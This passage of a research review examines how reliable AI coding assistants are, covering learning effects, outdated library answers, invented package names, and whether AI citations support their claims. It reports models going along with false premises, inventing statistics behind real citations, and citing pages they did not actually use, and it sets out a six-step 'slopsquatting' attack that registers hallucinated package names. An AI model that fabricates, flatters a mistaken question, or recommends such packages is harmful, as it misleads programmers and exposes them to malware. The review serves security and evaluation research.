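| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who asked the assistant only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write all the code, and scored far higher on the quiz. But the groups were very small and people chose their own approach, so those who scored well may have been more interested in learning. Retyping the generated code instead of pasting it took longer and made no noticeable difference to the quiz score.

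Participants also had little reason to learn. Shen and Tamkin paid them a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. Some people in the assistant group later said they had felt "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked. Someone who expected to use the library every day might have made more effort. The quiz came immediately after the task, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted a month.

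Research in other subjects also suggests that how people use AI matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. A GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but the students who used it later scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had practiced without AI. In another trial, 968 people practiced empathetic communication with feedback from an AI and improved considerably. They did the practice themselves, which fits the good results of the people who used the assistant only to learn about Trio's concepts.

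There is little evidence on long-term effects. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer groups of learners practice differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with AI use. It can't show that AI caused the change, and it relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial for causal evidence.

### Which results still apply?

The early figures for speed and correctness are a poor guide to current tools. The assistants of 2023 and 2024 mostly answered from training alone and couldn't test their own code. Coding agents can look things up and run tests, so the advantage over search on small, well-defined tasks like these is probably larger now. Stack Overflow's lead in debugging is especially unlikely to have lasted, because it was based on a handful of participants and agents can now test their own fixes.

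Retrieval should also help an assistant find a particular flight page or the right dates for a summit, but it doesn't necessarily stop the assistant from agreeing with a mistake in the question. Xu and colleagues' experiment can't show how often current models do this.

The findings on understanding depend less on the quality of the model. Shen and Tamkin's assistant could already solve both tasks completely, so a better one would not have changed much for people who handed over the work, though it could explain code more clearly to anyone who asked. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further because they require even less participation, but they didn't test this.

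How much the loss matters depends on what programmers will still have to do themselves. Someone who needs a library only once may lose nothing by not learning it. Shen and Tamkin worry about people who have to supervise AI-written code, because the assistant group fell furthest behind at finding errors.

These comparisons are getting harder to repeat because it is hard to find people who will work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions in the next pilot reduced the share only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and check screen recordings. Researchers who run such comparisons also have to decide whether the search group may read the AI summaries above the links.

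## How often are AI answers to technical questions wrong, and in what ways?

The error rate of AI answers depends on the questions and on what counts as an error. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models of the time solved only about half of a set of problems built around changes between library versions. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) found that newer models named a nonexistent software package in 2.2% to 3.4% of their responses. In an older, much-quoted study, Kabir and colleagues found incorrect information in about half of ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions.

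The effect of an error can matter as much as how common it is. A programmer loses a few minutes to a mistake that stops the program, but one that lets it run may stay in the code for years. Code that used the pandas method `append` was at first outdated but still worked, and later it crashed.

| How the error shows itself | Example | Usual cause |
|---|---|---|
| The code fails at once | A function or package that doesn't exist | The model produced a plausible name, or the function disappeared after the training cutoff |
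| The code runs but is outdated or insecure | A deprecated command, or a connection that skips a security check | Old and careless code is common in the training text |
| The answer is right in general but wrong for this version or system | An option that only newer versions have | The training text mixes versions |

Without retrieval, a model produces a function's name by predicting likely text, not by looking it up in a list. The most likely name is almost always the real one if the function is popular, but if it is rarely used, a made-up name that follows the library's naming habits may be just as likely. This is why invented names tend to look right.

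Models also make errors about things that changed after their training cutoff. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, found that all 16 models they tested on Python invented more packages when the request involved questions or packages popular in the past year.

### Answers for the wrong version

A later cutoff doesn't solve the version problem, because many programs use older versions of libraries. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) examined about 70,000 files in which public projects list the libraries they need, and found that many projects were well behind the newest release. Upgrading takes work and can break other parts of a program.

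Models learn from code and documentation for many versions of the same software at once. Cipollone and colleagues explain that training compresses this material into a single set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, with no explicit way of keeping the versions apart. A model trained on the right answer for version 1.8 may therefore still give the answer for version 1.9.

Misra and colleagues tested how well models write code for specific library versions, using 328 Python problems covering 26 libraries. Each request named the version to use, and the researchers ran the resulting code against hidden tests with that version installed. The versions dated from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. The strongest models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed the tests on 48% to 51% of the problems.

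In one problem, GPT-4o-mini had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the seaborn library. It used the parameter `bw`, which that version had deprecated in favor of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The answer failed the test, but deprecated parameters usually keep working for a while, so some of the failures in this test would only have caused trouble later. The researchers also chose every problem because something in the library had changed, so the results don't imply that half of all ordinary answers would fail.

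Giving GPT-4.1 relevant documentation raised its score from 48.5% to 58.5%. Showing it the error message from a failed test and letting it try again raised the score to 63.4%, and the same step raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 44.2% to 70.4%. Seeing the error seems to have helped more than seeing the documentation, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the visible test revealed part of what the hidden tests would check. The coding agent Claude Code, which could search the internet and run commands, solved 48.8% of the problems, the same as its underlying model did without tools.

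Cipollone and colleagues tested newer models on 29 versions of three scientific Python libraries. The models had to fill in a missing function call, name a function from its description, or recall its parameters. GPT-5.5 scored 92.3 out of 100 on functions that had stayed the same in every version and 86.1 on functions that had changed, appeared or disappeared. The scores were 89.3 and 82.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 87.8 and 78.5 for Gemini 3 Flash.

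These scores show that the problem has persisted through several generations of models. They don't measure how much models have improved since GitChameleon 2.0, because recalling one function is easier than writing code that passes a test. The gap was widest for the newest library versions, and the researchers found that closeness to the training cutoff didn't explain it. Three of the models scored higher when allowed to reason at length before answering, but the gap still grew from release to release.

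Surprisingly, telling the model which version to use, the obvious thing for a programmer to try, didn't help. This may be partly because more than four-fifths of the functions in that task were stable, so the version made no difference to them. Adding a description of the missing function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Cipollone and colleagues take this as evidence that documentation helps, but the description also specified what the missing call should do, which may have been unclear from the code alone.

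When the models picked the wrong function, they often picked a real one from the same library. A coding agent may miss this kind of mistake, because it usually looks something up only when it has some sign that its knowledge is incomplete, such as an error message. An older function that still runs gives no such sign. Cipollone and colleagues tested models without tools, so they couldn't measure how many of these mistakes an agent would catch.

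### Code that runs but shouldn't

Measured error rates can depend heavily on whether outdated code counts as an error. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) used tasks selected because they involved deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers advise against using. It scored the same answers by a lenient standard that accepted deprecated functions and a strict one that did not. When the task was to move existing code to another version, the best of the specially adapted models scored 80.5% by the lenient standard and 50.0% by the strict one, so about three in ten of its answers worked but used deprecated functions.

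A programmer who only wants a chart for tomorrow's meeting can reasonably ignore the difference, but in a program that will be used for years, the deprecated function will cause a crash at the next upgrade.

Insecure code is worse because it may never crash. For example, if a program can't connect to a website because the site's security certificate fails a check, turning off the check removes the error but also lets an attacker impersonate the site. Public code contains many such shortcuts, and models learn from them. Spracklen and colleagues cite tests of early code-generating models in which 40% of the code had a flaw from a standard list of 25 dangerous weaknesses. The tests covered situations chosen because such flaws were likely, and the models date from around 2021, so the figure is a poor guide to what current assistants write.

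### Invented packages

Package hallucination, in which an AI recommends a software package that doesn't exist, is the error researchers have counted most carefully. It is easy to count because programmers get most packages from central registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Researchers can check whether a registry has a package by that name without judging whether the advice was good.

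Churilov put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. Half the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Churilov extracted the package names from installation commands and import statements (the lines that load a library into a program). In November 2026, Churilov looked up the names on the live registries and counted a name as invented if no package with that name existed when the model gave it.

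| Model | Invented names, % of package mentions | Responses with an invented name, % | Python responses only, % | JavaScript responses only, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 | 4.15 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 | 5.11 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 | 5.88 | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 | 4.68 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 | 3.85 | 0.59 |

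GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per response, mainly because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. Churilov describes all five models as frontier models, but Haiku and GPT-5.4-mini are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families, and companies have since released stronger models.

Churilov repeated a test by Spracklen and colleagues, who put the same questions to 16 models in 2024. In their 576,000 code samples, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%. By this measure, the commercial models of 2026 were hardly better than the best model of 2024, although they were far better at programming.

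The two sets of figures are less comparable than they look. Spracklen and colleagues found installation commands in only 7% of the output, so they also asked each model twice which packages the code or the task would require. Asking may have produced package names that the model would never have put in the code. Churilov used only names that appeared in the responses. The test questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates misleadingly low.

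Churilov also reports that the gap between commercial and open models has disappeared. However, the only open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, has 671 billion parameters, while most of the open models in 2024 had between 1 billion and 34 billion. Small models that people run on their own computers may still do much worse.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger one as a backup, on 300 Python requests. About a third of the requests were designed to lead the model to invent something. On routine tasks, the small model's answers still contained a suspicious package name after a retry in at most about 10% of cases. On the most leading requests, the figure was 73%.

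Raj and Sahu's detector flagged 179 of 823 package names, but half of the flagged names did exist on PyPI. They describe these existing packages as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. The most common was `pil`, with 36 flags. Python programs correctly import the image library Pillow under the name `PIL`, so many of the flags may have been false alarms. Churilov avoided most mistakes of this kind by not counting the import names of real packages.

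Mixing up the two names can still cause trouble. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) gives the example of someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files and installs `tabula` instead of `tabula-py`. The `tabula` package exists, but it formats plain-text tables, doesn't handle PDFs and was last updated in 2012.

Questions that contain an invented name are especially risky. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request for help with a nonexistent npm package for loading settings from a file. Sixteen of 17 models answered as if the package existed. DeepSeek V3.2 supplied an installation command, a usage example, a list of options and a security tip. In another case, a model attributed a nonexistent package to Microsoft, which would make a reader less likely to check it. Xu and colleagues saw the same weakness when ChatGPT accepted the wrong dates for the climate summit.

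### How the risk adds up

A rate of 2% or 3% per response sounds small, but programmers ask many questions. If each response has a probability p of containing an invented package, the probability of getting at least one in n responses is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If responses are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 contains an invented name is 66% at Churilov's lowest rate (2.15%) and 82% at the highest (3.39%). On average, one or two of the 50 would contain an invented name.

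The risk depends heavily on the programming language, although the formula assumes it is the same for every request. The probability over 50 requests is 86% to 95% at the Python rates and 26% to 43% at the JavaScript rates. Questions from Stack Overflow also led to fewer invented names than model-written questions did, so someone who mostly asks common questions should do better than average.

The formula also assumes that requests are independent, and they usually aren't. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented package and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Someone who asks 50 questions about one project may therefore get the same invented name repeatedly, or none at all. The true chance of getting at least one is lower than the formula gives, but the average number is the same.

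The calculation applies only to models answering from their training. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for another. Most invented names cause no harm beyond that error, unless someone has registered a package under the name.

### Slopsquatting

Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word "slopsquatting", according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). It means registering package names that models invent, so that people who follow the advice install the attacker's code. Churilov describes the attack in six steps:

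1. The attacker asks one or more models programming questions and notes which packages in the answers don't exist. Churilov's own test of five models cost about $1,160.
2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of these names. Anyone with an email address can do this for free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first uploads.
3. A programmer asks the same model, or a related one, a similar question.
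4. The model's answer includes the invented name.
5. The programmer's installation tool finds the name in the registry and fetches the attacker's package.
6. The malicious code runs on the programmer's computer.

Normally, an invented package fails at once. The attacker removes the error message that would have exposed it, so the installation appears to work.

The attack depends on models inventing the same package names repeatedly, and even models from different companies invent some of the same ones. All five models Churilov tested had 104 invented names in common, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. More than half of these differ by a single character from the name of a real package. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, some of which call a package by an informal name, or that they apply naming conventions too widely. An attacker who registers one of these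 names could reach users of several assistants, although the registries block some of the names.

Harmless tests show that people do install packages whose names AI models have invented. According to the security company Aikido, a researcher named Lanyado registered one such name, `huggingface-cli`, and the package received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the installation command into the instructions for one of its own projects.

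Invented names can also spread without an attacker. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen reports finding the name `react-codeshift` in 237 public code repositories in January 2026. A model had apparently merged the names of two real tools, and people had then copied the result from one set of instructions for AI agents to another. Eriksen, who works at Aikido, registered the name before anyone else could, and the empty package began to receive downloads. Aikido sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to publicize them, but the episode shows how an invented name can end up in written sources, where an agent that retrieves them will find apparent support for the wrong name.

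Official-looking documentation can also contain names that nobody has claimed. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found such names on 120 web domains, in files that the sites provide for AI systems to read. An attacker could claim one of these names even if no model had invented it. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that researchers have used names invented by AI models to run their own code through popular AI assistants.

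It is harder to say how often criminals do this. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names after about six months and found that someone had registered 25 of them (1.1%). At least one contained malware. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or people protecting the name. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

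Churilov's list of the names shared by all five models was accidentally public for most of this period. This doesn't seem to have attracted attackers, since people registered published and unpublished names at about the same rate. But the groups were small, so the comparison could have detected only a large increase, from about 1% to more than 10%.

Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reports a much bigger campaign, in which attackers published nearly 800 malicious npm packages within 48 hours. The names resembled those that AI models invent, but this doesn't prove that the attackers got them from a model, because plausible names also fool people searching by hand.

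### Do further questions fix the code?

Someone who gets a bad answer can complain and ask again. Zhong, Zou and Adams (2025), in *Developer-LLM Conversations*, studied such follow-ups in CodeChat, a collection of 587,568 conversations in which ChatGPT produced code. The conversations took place on a free public service between April 2023 and July 2025, and 81% ended after one question and one answer.

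The researchers checked the code with programs that look for problems without running it. In the first answers, 30.8% of the Python snippets used a variable they hadn't defined, and 8.0% had a syntax error, so Python couldn't read them. Of the JavaScript snippets, 75.3% used an undefined variable and 14.4% had a syntax error.

The figures for undefined variables aren't error rates, because a snippet often relies on variables that already exist in the user's program. The one-line fix for the pandas error, for example, uses `df` without defining it. Syntax errors are stronger evidence of a defect, though they can also appear when an answer deliberately leaves out part of the code.

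Zhong and colleagues checked whether code improved over conversations in which the user and ChatGPT worked on similar code for at least five rounds. The share of Python answers with undefined variables rose from 23.5% to 32.8%, while import errors fell from 48.3% to 44.6%. The share of Java answers lacking required comments fell from 78.1% to 63.4%, and the share with local variables that could have been marked as unchangeable fell from 51.6% to 41.3%. In JavaScript, C++ and C#, the most common problems didn't change significantly.

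Further questions therefore didn't reliably produce cleaner code, though they may still have helped. Users may have asked for only the changed part of a program in later rounds, which would increase the number of undefined variables. The researchers also didn't check whether the code did what the user wanted, and people who got a good answer early had no reason to continue for five rounds.

Zhong and colleagues then looked at 383 cases in which a syntax error disappeared from one answer to the next. The most common message before the correction, at 23%, pointed out the mistake and asked for a fix. The sample contained only successful corrections, so it can't show whether this approach works better than others. Zhong and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to coding agents.

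### How reliable were the answers on the web?

People also posted plenty of outdated and insecure code. Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, studied answers that other users had called obsolete. They estimated that 58% were already obsolete when posted, and found that only about a fifth were ever updated. A visible comment could still warn the reader, as mozway's did in the pandas thread.

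Insecure snippets have spread from Stack Overflow into finished products. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps for code that matched security-related snippets from the site. They found matches in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. A match doesn't prove that a developer got the code from Stack Overflow, since the same lines may have appeared in a blog or a manual. The 97.9% is also a share of apps, not of Stack Overflow answers.

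Acar and colleagues (2016) tested the influence of the source directly in *You Get Where You're Looking For*, which had 54 Android developers, students and professionals, write security-related code under time pressure. Some could use only Stack Overflow, some only the official documentation, some only books, and some any source they liked. The Stack Overflow group wrote significantly less secure code than the groups using official documentation or books, but the official documentation group produced significantly less working code.

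The researchers also read the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants had opened. Only 25% were helpful for the task, and 17% contained secure code. Developers under pressure thus had to choose between a source that helped them finish and one that helped them avoid security mistakes. AI assistants may, like Stack Overflow, help developers finish but do less to prevent security mistakes, since they also produce ready-to-use code and models have learned from the site's answers.

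### No fair comparison yet

Error rates for AI and human answers are hard to compare directly. Zhong and colleagues found syntax errors in 9.4% of ChatGPT's C++ snippets and cite an earlier study that found them in 20.0% of C and C++ snippets on Stack Overflow. But the snippets answered different questions, and people on Stack Overflow often posted fragments that they never meant to run alone. Only 0.12% of C# snippets on the site could be compiled (turned from source code into a runnable program), but a snippet that doesn't compile can still be a correct answer.

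No fair comparison of error rates between AI answers and web sources seems to exist. Churilov's test has no matching count of how often tutorials and forum posts name packages that don't exist, and Acar and colleagues ran their experiment years before AI assistants were available. Even a matched count would not show how people choose among answers. A reader on Stack Overflow could skip a bad answer and take the one below it, whereas an assistant usually gives only one answer.

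In a fair test, people would solve the same current problems with the same fixed library versions, some using search and others an AI assistant. A reviewer who didn't know which tool each person had used would then check their final answers for outdated and insecure code as well as crashes. The experiment by Weber and colleagues came closest, but it was small, used assistants from before 2025 and didn't examine security.

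## Where does an AI answer come from, and do its citations support it?

When a model answers from training alone, nobody can trace the answer to its sources. An assistant that searches the web first can give links, and most of them lead to a page on the right subject. But in audits from 2025 and 2026, only about 40% to 80% of most systems' citations supported the statement they were attached to. The audits used general research questions, so the share for programming questions could differ.

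### Answers from training alone

Each text in the training data slightly changes many of a model's parameters, and later texts change the same ones again. A model trained on thousands of pages recommending `concat` therefore keeps no list of them. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, explains that the parameters don't link back to the training data by default. The major AI companies also keep the training data of their best-known models secret, so outsiders can't search it for a likely origin. Even if they could, a common line of code would turn up in many places, and nothing would show which of them influenced the answer.

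Asking a model without retrieval for its source doesn't reveal where the answer came from, because the model produces a plausible reference the same way it produces the rest of the answer. For the pandas fix, it would probably name the pandas documentation. That page exists and is worth reading, but the model may have learned the fix mostly from forum threads.

For less familiar subjects, the plausible reference may not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4 invented 47% of the computer science titles it gave as references, and Llama 2 7B, a small open model, invented 77%. When asked repeatedly who had written an invented work, the models gave inconsistent lists of authors, which they didn't do for real works. In a 2023 test on 42 subjects, GPT-4 invented 18%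 of its references and GPT-3.5 invented 55%, so the rate depends heavily on the model and the questions. Newer models may do better, but even a real reference doesn't show where the answer came from.

### From question to link

Retrieval gives the assistant real documents to point to. The process has roughly five steps, and attribution can fail at each of them:

1. The assistant turns the question into a search query. If it leaves out the version of pandas, the results may describe the wrong one.
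2. A search engine ranks the pages. The outdated pandas page may come first, or a page that another model wrote. Rao and colleagues note that the developers of WebGPT, an early browsing model, said it was "not trained to judge the reliability of sources".
3. The system selects passages from the pages and passes them to the model. A passage can lose the heading that said which version it was about.
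4. The model writes an answer, using both the passages and what it learned in training. It may misread a passage, for example by turning "deprecated since version 1.4.0" into "removed in version 1.4.0".
5. The system attaches links. A link to the release notes, which give the date of the change, may end up behind a sentence about how fast `concat` runs.

Some systems write the links along with the answer, while others finish the answer and then look for pages that support it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that links added afterwards can't show how the model arrived at the answer, even if the pages support it.

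A bad page is especially hard to notice because an answer can cite it accurately. An outdated page misleads whoever retrieves it, as an old internal wiki did at Amazon. Machine-written pages can also repeat a model's mistake, as happened with the invented package `react-codeshift`.

Sometimes the link itself is invented. Rao and colleagues tested about 23,000 links that ten models and agents gave in answer to research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links didn't open, and 3% to 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, so those pages had probably never existed. Rao and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, but the archive doesn't have every page, so some of the links they counted as invented may have led to real pages that later disappeared.

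Deep research tools run many searches and write a long report with citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the worst result: 13.3% of its links were made up, compared with 3.5% for OpenAI's deep research tool. Broken links are fairly easy to fix, though. When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a small program for checking links, fewer than 1% of the links in the models' final answers were confirmed dead. However, a working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the answer.

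### How to score citations

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defined two measures that later audits have used or adapted. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that their cited sources fully support. Citation precision is the share of an answer's citations that support the statement they are attached to.

Suppose an assistant explains the change in pandas in 10 statements with 12 citations. The cited pages fully support 7 of the statements, and 9 of the citations support the statement they are attached to. Then:

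citation recall = 7 / 10 = 70%

citation precision = 9 / 12 = 75%

Recall measures how much of the answer a reader could confirm by following the links, and precision measures how often following a link would help. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. If the assistant deleted the three useless citations, precision would rise to 100%, but recall would stay at 70%. If it instead cited every page it had found after every statement, recall would probably rise and precision would fall sharply.

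Some statements need more than one source. For example, one page may say that pandas 2.0.0 removed `append`, and another may give the release date. If a sentence contains both facts and cites both pages, Liu and colleagues count both citations as supporting it, because the pages together cover the whole sentence. If part of the sentence were still unsupported, the sentence would not count as supported, and neither would its citations count as supporting it.

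Neither measure shows whether an answer is true. The three unsupported statements in the example may be correct, and an answer that recommends `append` and cites the outdated pandas page would score 100% on both measures.

### What the audits found

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines in February and March 2023, and had people compare the answers with the cited pages. On average, 51.5% of the sentences in the answers were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. YouChat lowered the first average, with only 11.1% of its sentences fully supported, compared with between 59% and 69% for Bing Chat, NeevaAI and Perplexity. The questions included Google searches, Reddit questions and essay topics from an Oxford entrance exam, but no set of programming questions.

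The engines whose answers people found most useful had the lowest citation precision. This could be a coincidence, since there were only four engines, but Liu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Bing Chat often copied closely from its sources, so its citations usually supported what it said, even when the copied text didn't answer the question.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine systems, including later versions of Bing Chat, Perplexity and YouChat, on 303 questions in August 2025. Of the questions, 168 were debate questions, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from experts in fields including meteorology, medicine and human-computer interaction. In GPT-5's ordinary web search, 31.4% of the citations supported the statements they were attached to, compared with 79.1% in its deep research mode. The other deep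 research products mostly fell in between, with 72.3% for You.com, 62.1% for Copilot and 58.0% for Perplexity. For Gemini, the paper gives 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

The same audit reports that 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's deep research reports were not supported by any listed source. This is hard to reconcile with Perplexity's citation precision of 58.0%. Its reports had about six citations each, so three or four per report should have been correct. For both figures to be right, almost all of the correct citations would have to be attached to statements that didn't help answer the question. The precision figures are also approximate, because a language model judged the citations and agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of 0.62).

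Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models web search and 130 research questions. They checked separately whether each cited link opened, whether the page was about the right subject, and whether it supported the facts in the statement that cited it. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on the right subject. But the share that supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's links opened and 94% were on the right subject, but only 48% supported the facts. Someone who opens such a link and glances at the title will usually be reassured, even when the page doesn't contain the claim.

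More searching seemed to make the citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied how many times two models could use tools such as search. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4, and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models struggle to keep track of so many sources.

The scoring method may also have contributed to the fall. When a link came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to every earlier sentence without its own link. A link meant only for the last sentence could therefore fail several times. If the models wrote longer passages after more searching, this rule would have lowered their scores more.

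*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three freely available deep research systems on 20 research questions. Recall was 58.7% for NVIDIA's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

| Audit | Systems | Questions | Citations that support their statement | Statements with full support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | 4 AI search engines | 1,450, general | 64–90% | 11–69% |
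| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2025 | 9 search and deep research products | 303, debate and expert | 31–79% | Not comparable |
| Onweller and colleagues, 2026 | 14 models with web search | 130, research | 24–77% | Not measured |
| Hirsch and colleagues, 2026 | 3 free deep research systems | 20, research | 88% for AI-Q, on 50 questions | 7–59% |

The table can't show whether citations have improved since 2023, because the questions, the judges and the scoring rules all changed. Citing sources well is also harder in a long research report than in a short answer.

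None of these audits reports separate results for programming. Some of the research questions were about technology, but the answers were meant to be reports, not working code. Onweller and colleagues' software removed blocks of code, the part a programmer would be most likely to copy, before looking for citations.

Citations for programming answers could be better than these figures suggest, because official documentation often describes plainly what a command does. They could also be worse, because the audits would miss links to the wrong version of a library's documentation. The documentation for two versions can look almost identical, and the wrong one will still support the statement.

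### Where long reports lose their sources

A deep research system is often a chain of agents. In the systems Hirsch and colleagues studied, one agent searches and summarizes what it finds, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third assembles the final report. Both the facts and the citations can change as they pass from one agent to the next.

Hirsch and colleagues traced each badly supported sentence to the agent where the problem started. An agent could invent something, rely on uncited material, drop a citation, or keep only some of the citations a sentence needed. They used a language model to sort the errors, and it chose the same category as human raters for 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

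Summaries of a single page were the most reliable. In MS-Agent, fewer than 1% of sentences in these summaries had a problem. In AI-Q, the search agent's summaries combined all the pages found for a query, and 62% of their sentences had a problem. To trace a claim, a reader is probably better off with an excerpt from one page than with a paragraph that merges several.

The agent that assembled AI-Q's final reports introduced about 85% of their errors. Most were citation errors, and about three in ten were fabrications. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's own notes instead of the original pages, so readers couldn't trace the information to its source. TrajectoryKit used a small model throughout, and its last agent often cited real sources for precise statistics it had invented. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's for general quality, so a polished report can have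 very poor sourcing.

Hirsch and colleagues then told AI-Q's last agent not to use information without citations. On a set of 50 questions, recall, the share of statements needing support that had it, rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. Each figure was uncertain by three to four points, so some of the gain may be chance. Precision, the share of links that supported their statements, was already 87.6% before the change.

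### When the cited page wasn't the source

Even a citation that supports its statement may not show where the model got the answer. Wallat and colleagues give the example of someone asking for the capital of Germany. The model may get "Berlin" from a retrieved document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then cite a document that agrees. The answer and the link are identical in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote.

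Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model built to answer from retrieved documents. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to other documents and asked the questions again. When a phrase came up again in the new answer, the model cited the altered document for it in 57% of cases if that document was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12% if it was random. The model seemed to choose its citations at least partly by matching words. The 57% applies only to these planted phrases, though others have quoted it as the share of all citations that are unfaithful.

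In November 2026, Abbas, Zia and Windridge used a more direct test in *Cited but Unused*. They took a fact, usually a date, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false fact, it had used the passages; if it gave the original, it had relied on memory. The six models answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases where the test gave a clear result.

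The four larger models still gave citations for 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, although the passages now gave a different date. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying the claims from memory.

The rates depended on how wrong the false date was. One model answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the date was off by two to five years and 16.3% of the time when it was off by more than a century. The models were also small, with at most about 15 billion parameters, and the questions were about general knowledge. Within one family of models, the larger ones answered from memory more often, but in about a quarter of all cases the largest one's answer also included a warning that the source seemed wrong. It is therefore hard to predict how a much larger model would handle code documentation.

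If a model answers from memory and the page it cites agrees, the reader loses little, because the page still supports the answer. But a model that learned pandas' `append` from years of tutorials may recommend it while linking to a page that says to use `concat`. Even a supporting link is weaker evidence if the model chose it to fit an answer it already had, because it might have found a page for a wrong answer too, such as an outdated pandas page that recommends `append`.

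### What coding agents read

A coding agent often gives no citations at all, so the main evidence of its sources is the record of what it opened. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analyzed 557 real sessions that developers had agreed to share. They found 3,033 interactions with documentation in August 2026, when they took their copy of the data:

| Type of document | Share of interactions |
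|---|---|
| Instruction files for agents | 35.4% |
| Agents' working notes | 25.1% |
| Classical technical documentation | 10.6% |
| Everything else, such as task descriptions and README files | 28.9% |

Instruction files, often named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, set out how agents should work on a project. Working notes are plans and logs that agents write for their own use. Together, they made up 60.5% of the interactions. API references, a type of classical documentation that describes a library's commands one by one, made up only 1.3%.

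"Interactions" include writing as well as reading. When Gao and Chen counted only reading and searching, instruction files and working notes accounted for 57.4% of interactions, and API references for 2.3%. The sample overrepresented less common agents by design, and correcting for this lowered the 57.4% to about half. A language model identified many of the working notes, and nobody checked its labels.

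Gao and Chen could see only files stored with the project, so their figures don't show that agents ignore API references. They couldn't see web pages that an agent read, explanations inside the source code, or what the model had learned in training. The reference for a library like pandas is usually on a website, and an agent that read it there and then fixed the error would not have counted toward the 1.3%.

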